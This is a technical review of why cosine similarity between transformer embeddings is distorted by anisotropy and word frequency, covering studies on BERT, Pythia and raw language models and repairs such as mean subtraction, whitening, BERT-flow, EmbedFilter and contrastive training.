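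Godey and colleagues propose an explanation based on how attention assigns its weights. Each attention unit turns every token's vector into a query and a key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, after a softmax, determines how much information flows between them. Attention is sharp when most of the weight falls on a few tokens. When the researchers added the same vector to every input of an untrained BERT layer, attention became sharper as the added vector grew. The average cosine similarity between outputs was also slightly higher than between inputs, whatever the size of the added vector.

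They found a similar pattern in versions of BERT saved during training. The average query and the average key drifted along the same line, in the same or opposite directions, while attention became sharper. They suggest that training favours sharp attention and that a shared drift helps produce it.

There is a gap in this mechanism. Write a query as q̄ + q and a key as k̄ + k, where q̄ and k̄ are the averages. Their dot product is

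q̄ · k̄ + q · k̄ + (q̄ + q) · k

For a given query, q̄ · k̄ and q · k̄ are the same for every key, so the softmax cancels them. Aligning the average query q̄ with the average key k̄ therefore can't sharpen attention directly. A large q̄ can still sharpen it through q̄ · k, which shifts every query's attention towards the same tokens. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their results show correlations rather than causes, and that sharp attention may be possible without anisotropy.

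In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) reported that the large Pythia models are a direct counterexample because their vectors are isotropic. Pythia is a family of open language models of many sizes, with checkpoints saved throughout training. Machina and Mercer followed how isotropy and anisotropy develop during training and found that anisotropic models don't develop as earlier theories predicted. They also found that training tunes the final layer normalisation of the large Pythia models towards isotropy.

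Both findings can be right, because they can apply to different layers. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured average cosines in every layer of GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Gemma models. At every model size, most layers were anisotropic to some extent, but the last layer was either nearly isotropic or highly anisotropic. Within Pythia, only models with 160 million parameters or fewer had a highly anisotropic last layer. Attention may well create shared directions in a model's middle layers that the final normalisation then removes.

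The word "inherent" is still too strong. The large Pythia models are counterexamples in the last layer, which most text encoders take their vectors from, and MiT is an exception among the models that Godey and colleagues tested themselves.

Small size doesn't determine whether vectors align either. In the small Pythia models, the last layer's average cosine rose abruptly late in training, at about the time their predictions began to get worse. *Why do small language models underperform?* attributes the decline to context vectors having too few coordinates, under about 1,000, for the variety of predictions that language requires. But Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model with the same configuration as the smallest Pythia, except for the arrangement of its attention layers, and its predictions did not get worse, nor did its output table collapse.

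### Frequent words and amplified directions

Gao and colleagues, like Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, explain why vectors drift in a shared direction. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) focus more on dominant directions. They claim that frequent words confine much of the training signal to small regions of the space, where vectors vary mostly along a few directions, and that each update then strengthens those directions.

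The argument assumes that the vectors near a given word lie close to a smooth, curved surface. Over a short distance t, such a surface departs from its tangent plane by an amount proportional to t². With moderate curvature, a step of 0.1 along the surface departs from the plane by about 0.01. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the incoming vector and an error signal, so the departure contributes about a tenth as much to the gradient as the step does. The layer therefore learns the tangent directions faster, and its outputs come to depend on them more, which makes later gradients point even more toward them.

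Frequency matters because the argument only works when t is small. Bernas and colleagues measured how far each word's input vector was, on average, from its central position across training checkpoints. In Pythia and SmolLM2 models, which write text from left to right, the correlation between this distance and the logarithm of the word's frequency was about −0.5, so frequent words tended to move less. In two EuroBERT encoders, it was about −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT differs because it learns by filling in masked words and because its training data balances several languages.

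The main test covered ten models: three Pythia, two SmolLM2, two EuroBERT, OLMo-1B, Gaperon-1.5B and ModernCamemBERT. Bernas and colleagues took token vectors from the first 30% of training and found the main directions in which the vectors varied. They then compared the squared gradient per dimension along these directions with that along an equal number of directions at right angles to them.

Early in training, the gradient was often at least ten times stronger along the main directions, but the difference was usually smaller late in training. In the last layer of the larger EuroBERT, the ratio fell from 20.6 to 1.6.

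Removing the main directions usually made the gradients more even too, as measured by IsoScore*, a variant of IsoScore that Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) use in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* to control isotropy during training. For the first layer of SmolLM2-1.7B early in training, removing the main directions raised IsoScore* by 44%, while removing the comparison directions lowered it by 0.2%.

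The gradient that Bernas and colleagues measured is a sum of products with the incoming vectors, so it tends to be large in directions where those vectors vary a lot, whether or not they lie on a curved surface. The comparison shows that training acts mostly along directions that already dominate, but it is weak evidence that curvature or word frequency made them dominant. It also doesn't address the shared mean, which Bernas and colleagues subtract before computing the gradient.

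### Equally good models with different cosines

In some models, training doesn't determine the cosine. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for linear recommender models, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

Suppose user 1 rates film A 4 and film B 2, and user 2 gives the opposite ratings. The user vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the film vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) reproduce all four ratings as dot products. User 1's rating for film B is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2. If we multiply the films' first coordinate by any nonzero number s and divide the users' first coordinate by s, the factors cancel in every dot product.

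| s | User vectors | Film vectors | User 1's scores for A and B | Cosine between A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | (9, 1), (9, −1) | (1/3, 1), (1/3, −1) | 4 and 2 | −0.8 |
| 1 | (3, 1), (3, −1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (3, 1), (3, −1) | 4 and 2 | 0.8 |

In general, the cosine between the films is

(s² − 1) / (s² + 1)

We can give the films' cosine similarity any value between −1 and 1 by choosing s, without changing any predictions. The ratings don't determine s, so they don't determine whether the films come out as similar, unrelated or opposed.

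Whether training picks a particular s depends on the penalty that developers add to prevent overfitting. One common penalty applies only to the product of the model's two matrices. Rescaling doesn't change that product, so every s is equally good. Steck and colleagues show that, in a full-sized model of this kind, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0.

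Another common penalty adds λ times the sum of all the squared coordinates of the user and film vectors to the squared prediction error. This penalty does pick out one solution. In the example, a very small λ leads to s = √3, where the squares add up to 16, compared with 24 for s = 1 or s = 3. The cosine between the films is then 0.5, but it rises to 0.67 at λ = 1 and to 1 at λ = 2. The cosine is now unique for a given λ, but developers normally choose λ to make predictions accurate. Steck and colleagues leave open whether this solution gives the best similarities.

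They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. The pattern of cosines between the same items differed greatly across three reasonable rescalings of one trained model and a second model with the penalty on squared coordinates.

The result carries over fairly well to raw language models, which also learn from dot products, between context vectors and output vectors. If we multiply gⱼ and bⱼ in the final layer normalisation by 3 and divide coordinate j of every output vector by 3, the model makes the same predictions, but the cosines between its context vectors change. Weight tying limits this rescaling because the output vectors also serve as inputs. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep models, where different layers may have different penalties, but their proof covers only linear models.

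The derivation does not hold for a text encoder trained with cosine, as contrastive encoders commonly are. One network usually produces the vectors for both texts, so rescaling a coordinate multiplies it by s on both sides and the factors don't cancel. The cosine is also part of the loss, so changing it generally changes the loss. Rotating all the vectors together is still possible, but it leaves every cosine the same. Steck and colleagues recommend training on cosine as a remedy.

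The usual contrastive loss depends only on the differences between the cosines of matching and non-matching pairs, so adding the same amount to every cosine would leave it unchanged. This helps explain how a fine-tuned model such as E5-large can still give unrelated texts a cosine of about 0.70.

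## How frequent words distort similarity scores

Cosine similarity tends to be too low for common words when software compares single words in context. When software compares whole texts, however, the common words they share can push the score too high. A correction that raises the scores of common words would make this second error worse.

### Common words in context score too low

Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared the cosine similarity of BERT embeddings with human judgements in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*. They estimated how often each word appeared in BERT's training text from a copy of Wikipedia and word counts from a collection of books. Their first dataset, Word-in-Context (WiC), has 5,428 pairs of sentences that use the same word in either the same sense or different senses. "Carry", for example, has different senses in "You must carry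 your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". For each sentence in a pair, they averaged the word's vectors over BERT's last four layers, then computed the cosine between the two averages.

Frequent words might get lower cosines only because they have more meanings. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues analysed pairs in which the word had the same sense separately from pairs in which its sense differed. Their regression also included the word's number of dictionary senses, whether it had the same form in both sentences, and whether it was a noun or a verb.

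The second dataset, Stanford Contextualized Word Similarity (SCWS), has human ratings from 1 to 10. It also pairs different words, such as "dance" and "sing". The analysis of this dataset controlled for the human rating and the number of senses.

| Pairs | Change in cosine per doubling of frequency | Same, with controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same word, same sense (WiC) | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Same word, different senses (WiC) | −0.014 | −0.013 |
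| Same word (SCWS) | −0.020 | −0.016 |
| Different words (SCWS) | −0.011 | −0.008 |

The controls barely change the result. Doubling a word's frequency lowers cosine only slightly, but word frequencies vary widely. If one word is 1,000 times as frequent as another (about ten doublings), the cosine between two uses of the more frequent word would be about 0.10 lower, even when the sense is the same. A gap that size can easily decide whether a pair passes a threshold. At 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the WiC training pairs, cosine classified only 25% of pairs in the most frequent tenth as having the same sense, while people judged that 54% did.

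Rare words have the opposite problem. A follow-up paper, *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala, 2023), found that too many pairs of rare words scored above the similarity threshold. Scores for common words are therefore "too low" relative to a single threshold for all words, and the error is better described as a frequency bias that makes scores too high for rare words and too low for common ones.

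Correcting cosine for word frequency barely improves its overall agreement with human ratings. When Zhou and colleagues predicted the SCWS ratings from cosine, the number of senses and whether the two words were the same, adding frequency raised the explained variance from 44.3% to 44.6%. Frequency seems to matter much more for similarity thresholds than for overall agreement, at least if the correction is linear.

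### Why common words spread out

Frequent words probably distort similarity scores because their vectors vary more from sentence to sentence. Zhou and colleagues took ten Wikipedia sentences for each of 39,621 words and found the smallest ball containing all ten of the word's vectors. The correlation between the ball's radius and the logarithm of the word's frequency was 0.62. Multiple meanings explain only part of this correlation. Among words in the Word-in-Context (WiC) dataset, frequency alone explained 48% of the variation in radius, the number of senses alone explained 45%, and both together explained 58%.

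They illustrate the consequence in two dimensions. Suppose a disc contains all occurrences of a word, its centre is 10 units from the origin, and the vector w of another word just touches its edge. A disc of radius 3 covers an arc of 35° as seen from the origin, and a disc of radius 6 covers 74°. Suppose also that people would judge a pair of words similar when the angle between their vectors is within 26°, a cosine of 0.9. If the occurrences are spread evenly along the arc, 74% of those in the small disc are within 26° of w, but only 35% of those in the large disc are.

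Zhou and colleagues present this as intuition rather than as a proof for BERT's 768 dimensions. They also note that it doesn't explain why a frequent word has low similarity to itself across sentences. A simpler calculation covers that case in any number of dimensions. Write each occurrence as c + d, where c is the word's average vector and d is the deviation due to the sentence. If the deviations are equally long and at right angles to c and to each other, the cosine between two occurrences is

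|c|² / (|c|² + |d|²)

With |c| = 2 and |d| = 1, the cosine is 0.8. If |d| grows to 2, it falls to 0.5.

Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues propose vector length as a different cause. They averaged each word's BERT vectors over all its contexts and found that more frequent words tended to have longer average vectors. The correlation between length and log frequency was 0.38 for ordinary words and 0.17 for function words such as "the" and "of". They reason that cosine divides by the lengths, so longer vectors produce lower scores.

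This explanation doesn't work on its own, because stretching a vector increases the dot product by the same factor. If the dot product stays the same while the vectors get longer, the angle between them must have widened, and we still need to explain why. In the formula above, a longer average vector c would raise the cosine unless the deviations grew faster.

Their correction can still help, because in practice it adjusts the score for frequency. It divides the cosine by a factor α for each of the two words:

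α = 1 + m(b − log frequency)

For ordinary words, fitting on WiC gave m = 0.00427 and b = 4.821. A word with a log frequency of 14 has α = 0.96, so a cosine of 0.50 between two of its occurrences becomes 0.54. On separate WiC pairs, the correction raised the share of same-sense pairs that cosine accepted from 75% to 84%, but lowered the share of accepted pairs that were correct from 64% to 61%. Lowering the threshold for every pair would involve a similar trade-off. Unlike a lower threshold, the correction leaves rare words almost untouched, but it also unintentionally raised scores somewhat for words of medium frequency.

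Bernas and colleagues found that frequent words' stored input vectors move less during training. Zhou and colleagues measured the vectors that a finished model computes for a word in different sentences, and found that these spread out more for frequent words. Both findings can hold because attention adds information from each sentence, so a word with a very stable input vector can still end up in many different places. Bernas and colleagues also suggest that stable input vectors limit how much frequent words can vary in context. The results for BERT suggest the opposite, although Bernas and colleagues did not test BERT.

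### Shared common words raise the scores of whole texts

Pooling can give texts with many common words very similar vectors, even when the vectors of those words are dissimilar. Suppose every common word's vector is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a deviation of length 2, with the deviations at right angles to the shared part and to each other. Two such words have a cosine of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If we average 16 of them, the shared part keeps its length but the deviation shrinks to 2/√16 = 0.5, so two such averages have a cosine of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

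Real texts also contain words about their subject. Suppose a text's vector is 0.6c + 0.4x, where c stands for the common words and x for the text's own content, and an unrelated text's vector is 0.6c + 0.4y. If c, x and y have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the cosine is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 = 0.69

The entire score comes from the common words. Halving their contribution to 0.3 would reduce it to 0.36.

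Texts also differ in their proportion of common words, which can change their ranking. Suppose a question has the vector 0.6c + 0.4x, where c is the unit vector for common words, x is the unit vector for the question's content, and c is orthogonal to all content vectors. A wordy, unrelated passage with the vector 0.8c + 0.2y has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the question. A concise passage with the vector 0.4c + 0.6z scores only 0.69, even though its content z has a cosine of 0.5 with x. Without c, the scores would be 0 and 0.5, and the concise passage would rank first.

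*ConSERT* (2021), a paper on contrastive training, reports how well the cosine similarity of averaged BERT token embeddings agrees with human similarity ratings when the most frequent tokens are left out of the average. Leaving out 34 tokens, including the two special markers that BERT adds to every text, raised the average Spearman correlation over seven datasets from 0.54 to 0.62. Attention had already mixed information from these tokens into the others, so leaving them out probably doesn't remove all their influence.

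### Giving common words less weight

The classic remedy gives common words less weight instead of deleting them. Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, multiply each word's vector by

a / (a + p(w))

before averaging, where p(w) is the word's share of all words in a large corpus and a is a constant, usually 0.001.

| Share of all words | Weight |
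| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 |

If the shared part in the example above came entirely from words with a share of 0.05, and the content entirely from words with a share of 0.00001, the cosine of the unrelated texts would fall from 0.69 to about 0.001.

The weight a/(a + p(w)) comes from a simple model of how people produce text. In this model, each word either fits the current topic or appears regardless of it, with a probability proportional to the word's overall frequency. Before we know anything about the topic, the weight is exactly the probability that the word came from the topic. "The" is likely to appear whatever the topic, so it provides little evidence of what the text is about.

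Arora and colleagues tested the method on 22 sets of human similarity ratings, using averages of GloVe vectors. The weighting alone improved agreement with the ratings by about 5%. Also removing the direction that the text vectors share most brought the total improvement to about 13%. The words closest to that direction in one dataset included "just", "when", "even" and "but". On a set of ratings from 2012, the results were almost the same whether the word frequencies came from a corpus of one million words or one of three billion.

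Karipbayeva, Sorokina and Assylbekov (2020), in *A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings*, object that the derivation of smooth inverse frequency weighting uses an approximation that holds when the topic vector is close to zero, but then requires that vector to have length 1. They nevertheless confirmed that the weighting beats a plain average whether or not the shared direction is removed, though by less when it is. The formula is therefore better supported as a practical rule than as a consequence of the model.

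A related approach, *Zipfian Whitening* (2024), builds real word frequencies into whitening, a method that evens out the variance of the vectors.

Frequency is only a rough guide to importance. Arora and colleagues point out that their method gives little weight to "not", which can matter a lot for sentiment. If "not" makes up 0.5% of all words, its weight is 0.17, so the embeddings of "the bridge collapsed" and "the bridge did not collapse" become more similar. On one dataset of paraphrases, the full method reduced the correlation with human ratings from 0.48 to 0.36.

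### The "average token" in raw language models

Weighting words is harder to apply to a transformer because attention mixes common words into the vectors of other words before pooling. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead try to remove the influence of common words from the finished text vector. They tested this on the raw language models Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

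The first step was to check which tokens the text vectors correspond to, using the logit lens. This technique scores every token against the vector of a whole text, the way a model scores candidates for the next token. The text used was a short passage about the logit lens itself.

| Model | Top tokens before filtering | Top tokens after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | "G", "We", a quotation mark, "The" | "Language", "Lens", "anguage", "eca" |
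| Llama | "the", a comma, "a", a quotation mark | "activations", "neur", "ambre", "viewpoints" |
| Mistral | a comma, "the", "in", "a" | "hidden", "activation", "hidden", "Hidden" |

Before filtering, the top tokens reveal almost nothing about the passage. After filtering, most have some connection to it, although "eca" and "ambre" don't.

These common tokens are useful for the models' original task of predicting text. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) tested five language models on 50,000 short contexts from each of three collections of text. In every model and collection, at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations for more than 10,000 contexts. The tokens that recurred most were line breaks, punctuation and words such as "the" and "and". For one of the collections, Pythia's top prediction was right 39%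 of the time when it was such a token, compared with 28% for other tokens. Training a model to predict text therefore rewards keeping common words close to the top in most contexts, even though this makes the model's vectors worse for comparing meanings.

To find the part of the vector responsible, Wu and colleagues reconstructed an "average token". This is a vector h that would make the model predict every token at its overall frequency, as if it knew nothing about the context. If W is the matrix whose rows are the output vectors, the softmax formula implies

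W h = log p + b

where p lists the token probabilities and b is a number common to all tokens. Wu and colleagues estimated the frequencies p̂ from a public collection of training text, left out b, and solved for h:

ĥ = W⁺ log p̂

Here W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W. It gives the vector whose token scores come closest to the required ones. An exact match is generally impossible because the vector has fewer coordinates (896 in Qwen) than the vocabulary has tokens.

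Wu and colleagues next split the vector space into perpendicular directions using the singular value decomposition of W. Each direction has a singular value, which measures how strongly a step along it changes the token scores overall. They removed one direction at a time from the average token and measured how much the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. These scores changed most when they removed directions with the highest or lowest singular values. Scores of rare and randomly chosen tokens depended much less on these directions.

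Their filter, EmbedFilter, keeps only the directions in the middle:

filtered vector = V Vᵀ × text vector

The columns of V are the directions the filter keeps. They come from the model's output matrix, so the filter needs no training and no sample of texts. It also saves space, because storing only the coordinates along these directions, Vᵀ × text vector, gives exactly the same cosines as storing the full filtered vector.

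### How much the filter helps

Wu and colleagues tested the filter on 49 datasets from MTEB, a large benchmark for text embeddings. They obtained the text vectors with two kinds of prompt. PromptEOL has the model condense the text into one word, and ECHO repeats the text so that the model can use all of the first copy when it processes the second. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after filtering out half of the dimensions.

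| Model and prompt | All datasets | Similarity ratings | Classification | Retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, PromptEOL | 50.1 → 54.6 | 63.0 → 69.5 | 69.2 → 70.3 | 27.3 → 34.7 |
| Qwen, ECHO | 46.0 → 52.6 | 64.0 → 70.8 | 64.9 → 67.4 | 18.2 → 29.7 |
| Llama, PromptEOL | 55.1 → 56.8 | 75.2 → 76.7 | 73.4 → 73.8 | 25.5 → 29.7 |
| Llama, ECHO | 53.5 → 57.7 | 70.4 → 74.4 | 68.8 → 69.8 | 30.1 → 39.2 |
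| Mistral, PromptEOL | 49.5 → 51.5 | 64.2 → 66.6 | 71.3 → 71.2 | 20.9 → 24.6 |
| Mistral, ECHO | 53.2 → 56.1 | 72.8 → 74.7 | 71.6 → 71.8 | 28.4 → 35.0 |

The overall average rose in all six cases, and it stayed above the unfiltered score even when the filter kept only an eighth of the dimensions.

Retrieval scores rose by 3.7 to 11.5 points. These scores depend on the order of the passages, so the directions that the filter removes must cause ranking errors as well as inflate similarity values. Classification scores changed much less, by −0.1 to 2.5 points. The classification tasks train a small classifier on the vectors, and filtering helps it less because, unlike cosine, it can learn to ignore useless directions.

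The paper also compares different ways of discarding half of the dimensions, using Qwen with PromptEOL.

| What is removed | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50.07 |
| Directions at both ends (EmbedFilter) | 54.57 |
| Directions with the largest measured effect on frequent tokens | 54.19 |
| Directions with the lowest singular values | 53.19 |
| Random coordinates | 49.27 |
| A fixed half of the coordinates | 49.13 |
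| Directions with the highest singular values | 47.53 |
| Directions in the middle | 47.13 |

Discarding coordinates at random or by position lowers the score slightly, so having fewer dimensions does not itself help. Choosing directions by their measured effect on frequent tokens works almost as well as EmbedFilter, which supports the idea that frequent tokens are the problem. Because EmbedFilter scored higher, this method can't be the theoretical upper bound of the approach, which is what Wu and colleagues call it.

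Removing the directions with the lowest singular values brings more than two-thirds of the gain, while removing those with the highest makes the vectors worse. Wu and colleagues note that frequent tokens depend more on the directions with low singular values. But moving along one of these directions has little effect on any token's score. Vectors could therefore have large components along them that have nothing to do with words but still dominate the cosine. The experiments show convincingly that the filter improves raw vectors, but they are weaker evidence that frequent words are the whole reason. A more direct test would check whether the filter helps most with texts that contain many common words.

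### What remains after fine-tuning

Contrastive training seems to teach encoders a weighting similar to that of Arora and colleagues. If one text of a matching pair contains "guitar", the other is likely to contain related words, whereas "the" gives almost no clue about the match. A model that gives more weight to "guitar" should therefore identify matching pairs better.

Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (2023), using nine fine-tuned encoders and the three raw models they came from. They estimated each word's contribution to the text vector with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the vector's response as the input changes from blank tokens to the real text. They then compared these contributions with each word's information gain, which measures how much the word's presence changes the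 expected frequencies of the other words in the sentence.

When raw BERT's special first token was used as the sentence embedding, information gain explained 0% of the variation in the words' contributions, compared with 32% after a form of contrastive training called SimCSE. For MPNet, another raw encoder, the figure rose from 1% to 22% after fine-tuning. Mean-pooled BERT was the exception, with a slight fall from 24% to 23%. Even there, contributions rose about twice as steeply with information gain after fine-tuning as before.

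*ConSERT* found a similar result in its removal test. Leaving out frequent tokens raised raw BERT's correlation with human ratings by 0.08, but raised that of the paper's own fine-tuned model by less than 0.003. Contrastive training doesn't always remove the distortion this fully. In the same kind of test, *Contrastive Learning with Prompt-derived Virtual Semantic Prototypes for Unsupervised Sentence Embedding* (2022) found that SimCSE still improved without the most frequent tokens, while the paper's own fine-tuned model did best with all tokens included.

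Common words therefore probably inflate the scores of fine-tuned encoders much less than those of raw ones. These tests used models built on BERT and similar encoders, mostly with short sentences. Kurita and colleagues note that their findings don't cover models trained for retrieval. It remains unclear whether common words contribute to the baseline of about 0.70 in a retrieval model such as E5-large.

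There is less evidence about single words. Zhou et al. and Wannasuphoprasit et al. tested only raw BERT, so it is unclear whether frequent words still score too low after contrastive training. This matters most for methods that compare texts token by token, such as BERTScore, which rates generated text by the cosines between its tokens and those of a reference text. It matters less for search engines that compare one pooled vector per text, because they don't compute cosines between tokens.

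## Methods that repair the vectors and keep cosine

If the problem is in the vectors, software can repair them and keep using cosine similarity. Some methods adjust the encoder's finished vectors, using statistics from a sample of texts. Contrastive training takes more computation because it changes the encoder itself, but it has become the standard remedy.

Four vectors in the plane, A = (14, 12), B = (12, 14), C = (6, 8) and D = (8, 6), are enough to compare the repairs that need less computation. All their pairwise cosines are close to 1, and A's nearest neighbour is D, with a cosine of 0.998.

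### Subtracting the mean

1. Encode a sample of N texts and average their vectors: μ = (x₁ + … + x_N) / N.
2. Replace every vector x, including those of future queries, with x − μ.

In the example, μ = (10, 10), so the centred vectors are (4, 2), (2, 4), (−4, −2) and (−2, −4). The cosine between A and D falls from 0.998 to −0.8, and B becomes A's nearest neighbour at 0.8. Centring takes one subtraction per coordinate. It assumes that whatever all texts share is useless for telling them apart.

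Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, also test a variant that removes each vector's whole component along the mean:

x − (x · μ̂) μ̂, where μ̂ is μ scaled to length 1

The variant is less sensitive to errors in the estimated mean. If a sample gives the right direction but makes the mean 10% too long, subtraction leaves the same unwanted component in every vector. The variant avoids this error because it uses only the mean's direction, but it also discards any real differences between texts along that direction.

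### Removing the top directions

Centring does nothing about directions in which the vectors vary far more than in others. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found such directions in word2vec and GloVe vectors, which have 300 coordinates but much of whose variation lies in about ten directions. Their algorithm is:

1. Subtract the mean μ.
2. Use principal component analysis to find perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … of length 1, in order of how much the centred vectors vary along them.
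3. Remove the components along the first D directions:

x′ = (x − μ) − ((x − μ) · u₁) u₁ − … − ((x − μ) · u_D) u_D

The paper's printed formula uses x · uᵢ in the last step instead of (x − μ) · uᵢ. This adds the same term, −(μ · uᵢ) uᵢ, to every vector, so the version above is safer.

Mu and Viswanath suggest setting D to about d/100, which gives 3 for their vectors and 8 for BERT's 768 coordinates. They justify deleting the top directions by showing that a word's position along the first two depends strongly on its frequency. For GloVe, the deletion raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.46 to 0.52 on a set of rare words but lowered it from 0.77 to 0.74 on the oldest of the seven sets. When they averaged word vectors into sentence vectors, the deletion improved agreement with similarity ratings by about 4% over 21 datasets.

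Removing the top directions fails if one of them carries useful information. *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019) removed five directions and found that accuracy fell on several of nine sentence-classification tasks. It attributes the loss to syntactic information in the top directions. Mu and Viswanath had reported gains in 34 of 40 text-classification tests, but they used neural networks as classifiers, so the two results don't directly conflict.

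### Whitening

Whitening keeps all the directions and rescales them so that the vectors vary equally along each. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, apply it to sentence embeddings, written as rows:

1. Compute the mean μ of a sample.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, Σ = (1/N) × the sum of (xᵢ − μ)ᵀ(xᵢ − μ) over the sample.
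3. Decompose it as Σ = U Λ Uᵀ. The columns of U are the principal directions, and the diagonal of Λ holds the variance along each.
4. Set W = U Λ^(−1/2).
5. Replace every vector x with (x − μ) W.

In the example, Σ has 10s on the diagonal and 8s elsewhere. The variance is 18 along (1, 1)/√2 and 2 along (1, −1)/√2. The rows of W are (1/6, 1/2) and (1/6, −1/2), so A's centred vector (4, 2) becomes (4/6 + 2/6, 4/2 − 2/2) = (1, 1). B, C and D become (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1).

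| Repair | Cosine of A and B | Cosine of A and C | Cosine of A and D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.998 |
| Subtract the mean | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Subtract the mean and remove the top direction | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Whitening | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The three repairs give different answers about whether A resembles B or D, and the geometry alone can't show which is right. If the top direction records subject matter and the other records punctuation, centring gives the best answer and removing the top direction gives the worst. If the roles are reversed, removing the top direction is right. Whitening gives both directions equal weight. Standardising each coordinate would add nothing to centring here, because both coordinates already have the same variance and the imbalance lies along the diagonal.

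Su and colleagues argue that the cosine formula requires perpendicular axes with equal scales, and that uneven variance is a sign that the embeddings' axes don't meet this condition. The argument is weak because a collection of news and recipes should vary a lot along whatever direction separates the two, and whitening would shrink that difference to the size of a trivial one.

Whitening takes little computation, however. For 768 coordinates, Σ has about 590,000 entries, and each new text requires one multiplication by W. Keeping only the first k columns of W also reduces the number of coordinates to k. When Su and colleagues cut BERT's vectors to 256 coordinates, the correlation with human ratings on the STS benchmark fell only from 0.682 to 0.675. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) uses the same transformation but omits the factor 1/N, which changes the lengths of the vectors but not their cosines.

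### Mapping to an even distribution with an invertible network

Whitening equalises variances, but it can't straighten curved surfaces or fill gaps. In *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) argue that BERT's space has gaps around rare words where meaning is poorly defined. Their method, BERT-flow, trains a small network to map BERT's embeddings to a standard Gaussian distribution, which is the same in every direction.

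The network is a normalising flow, which means that it is invertible. If it turns an embedding u into z, training maximises the average of

log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂u)|

where p is the Gaussian density. The first term is largest at the origin, so on its own it would pull every embedding there. The second term measures how much the network expands the space around u, and it falls without limit as the network squeezes embeddings together.

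To keep the network invertible, Li and colleagues use additive coupling. A layer splits its input into two parts, leaves the first part unchanged and adds a function of it to the second:

y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ + g(x₁)

With g(a) = a², the input (2, 3) becomes (2, 7). To reverse the layer, we compute 7 − 2² = 3. The function g can be any neural network because we never need to invert g. Other layers rescale and shuffle the coordinates.

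The method keeps BERT fixed and trains the flow on embeddings of an unlabeled sample. Every later embedding then passes through the flow. This adds a second round of training and a second network to run for each text.

On the STS benchmark, Li and colleagues compared the flow with simpler repairs, starting from the average of BERT's last layer.

| Repair | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- |
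| None | 0.473 |
| Standardise each coordinate | 0.555 |
| Remove the top 10 directions | 0.604 |
| Standardise and remove the top 6 directions | 0.635 |
| BERT-flow | 0.656 |

The paper describes the flow's result as much better, but standardising the vectors and removing six directions achieves almost nine-tenths of the gain without training a network. However, the number of directions was chosen using labelled validation data, which the flow doesn't need.

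BERT-flow also made the cosine depend less on spelling. Across sentence pairs, raw BERT's cosine had a correlation of −0.50 with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. After the flow, the correlation was −0.28, close to the −0.25 between human similarity ratings and edit distance. This matters because a small edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, as with "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant."

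One of their tests comes closer to measuring relevance. It pairs questions with sentences that may or may not contain the answer and measures how often a correct pair scores above an incorrect one. For a BERT model already fine-tuned on sentence pairs, the flow raised this from 70% to 76%, which still left about a quarter of the comparisons wrong.

### Contrastive training

The repairs so far use only the distribution of the vectors, so they can't tell which differences matter. Contrastive training supplies examples of texts that should match. For a text with vector h, a matching text with vector h⁺, and a batch of N candidates h₁ to h_N that includes h⁺, the usual loss is

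ℓ = −log [ exp(cos(h, h⁺)/τ) / (exp(cos(h, h₁)/τ) + … + exp(cos(h, h_N)/τ)) ]

Contrastive training uses the softmax loss of next-word prediction, with candidate texts instead of words. The other texts in the batch are the negatives, and training updates the whole encoder.

The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the negatives with the highest cosines. Suppose the match has a cosine of 0.8 and two negatives have 0.6 and 0.2. At τ = 1, the match gets a probability of 0.42, and the loss pushes the nearer negative away about 1.5 times as hard as the farther one. At τ = 0.05, the match gets 0.98, and the loss pushes the nearer negative away about 3,000 times as hard. The temperature also affects the range of cosines the trained model produces.

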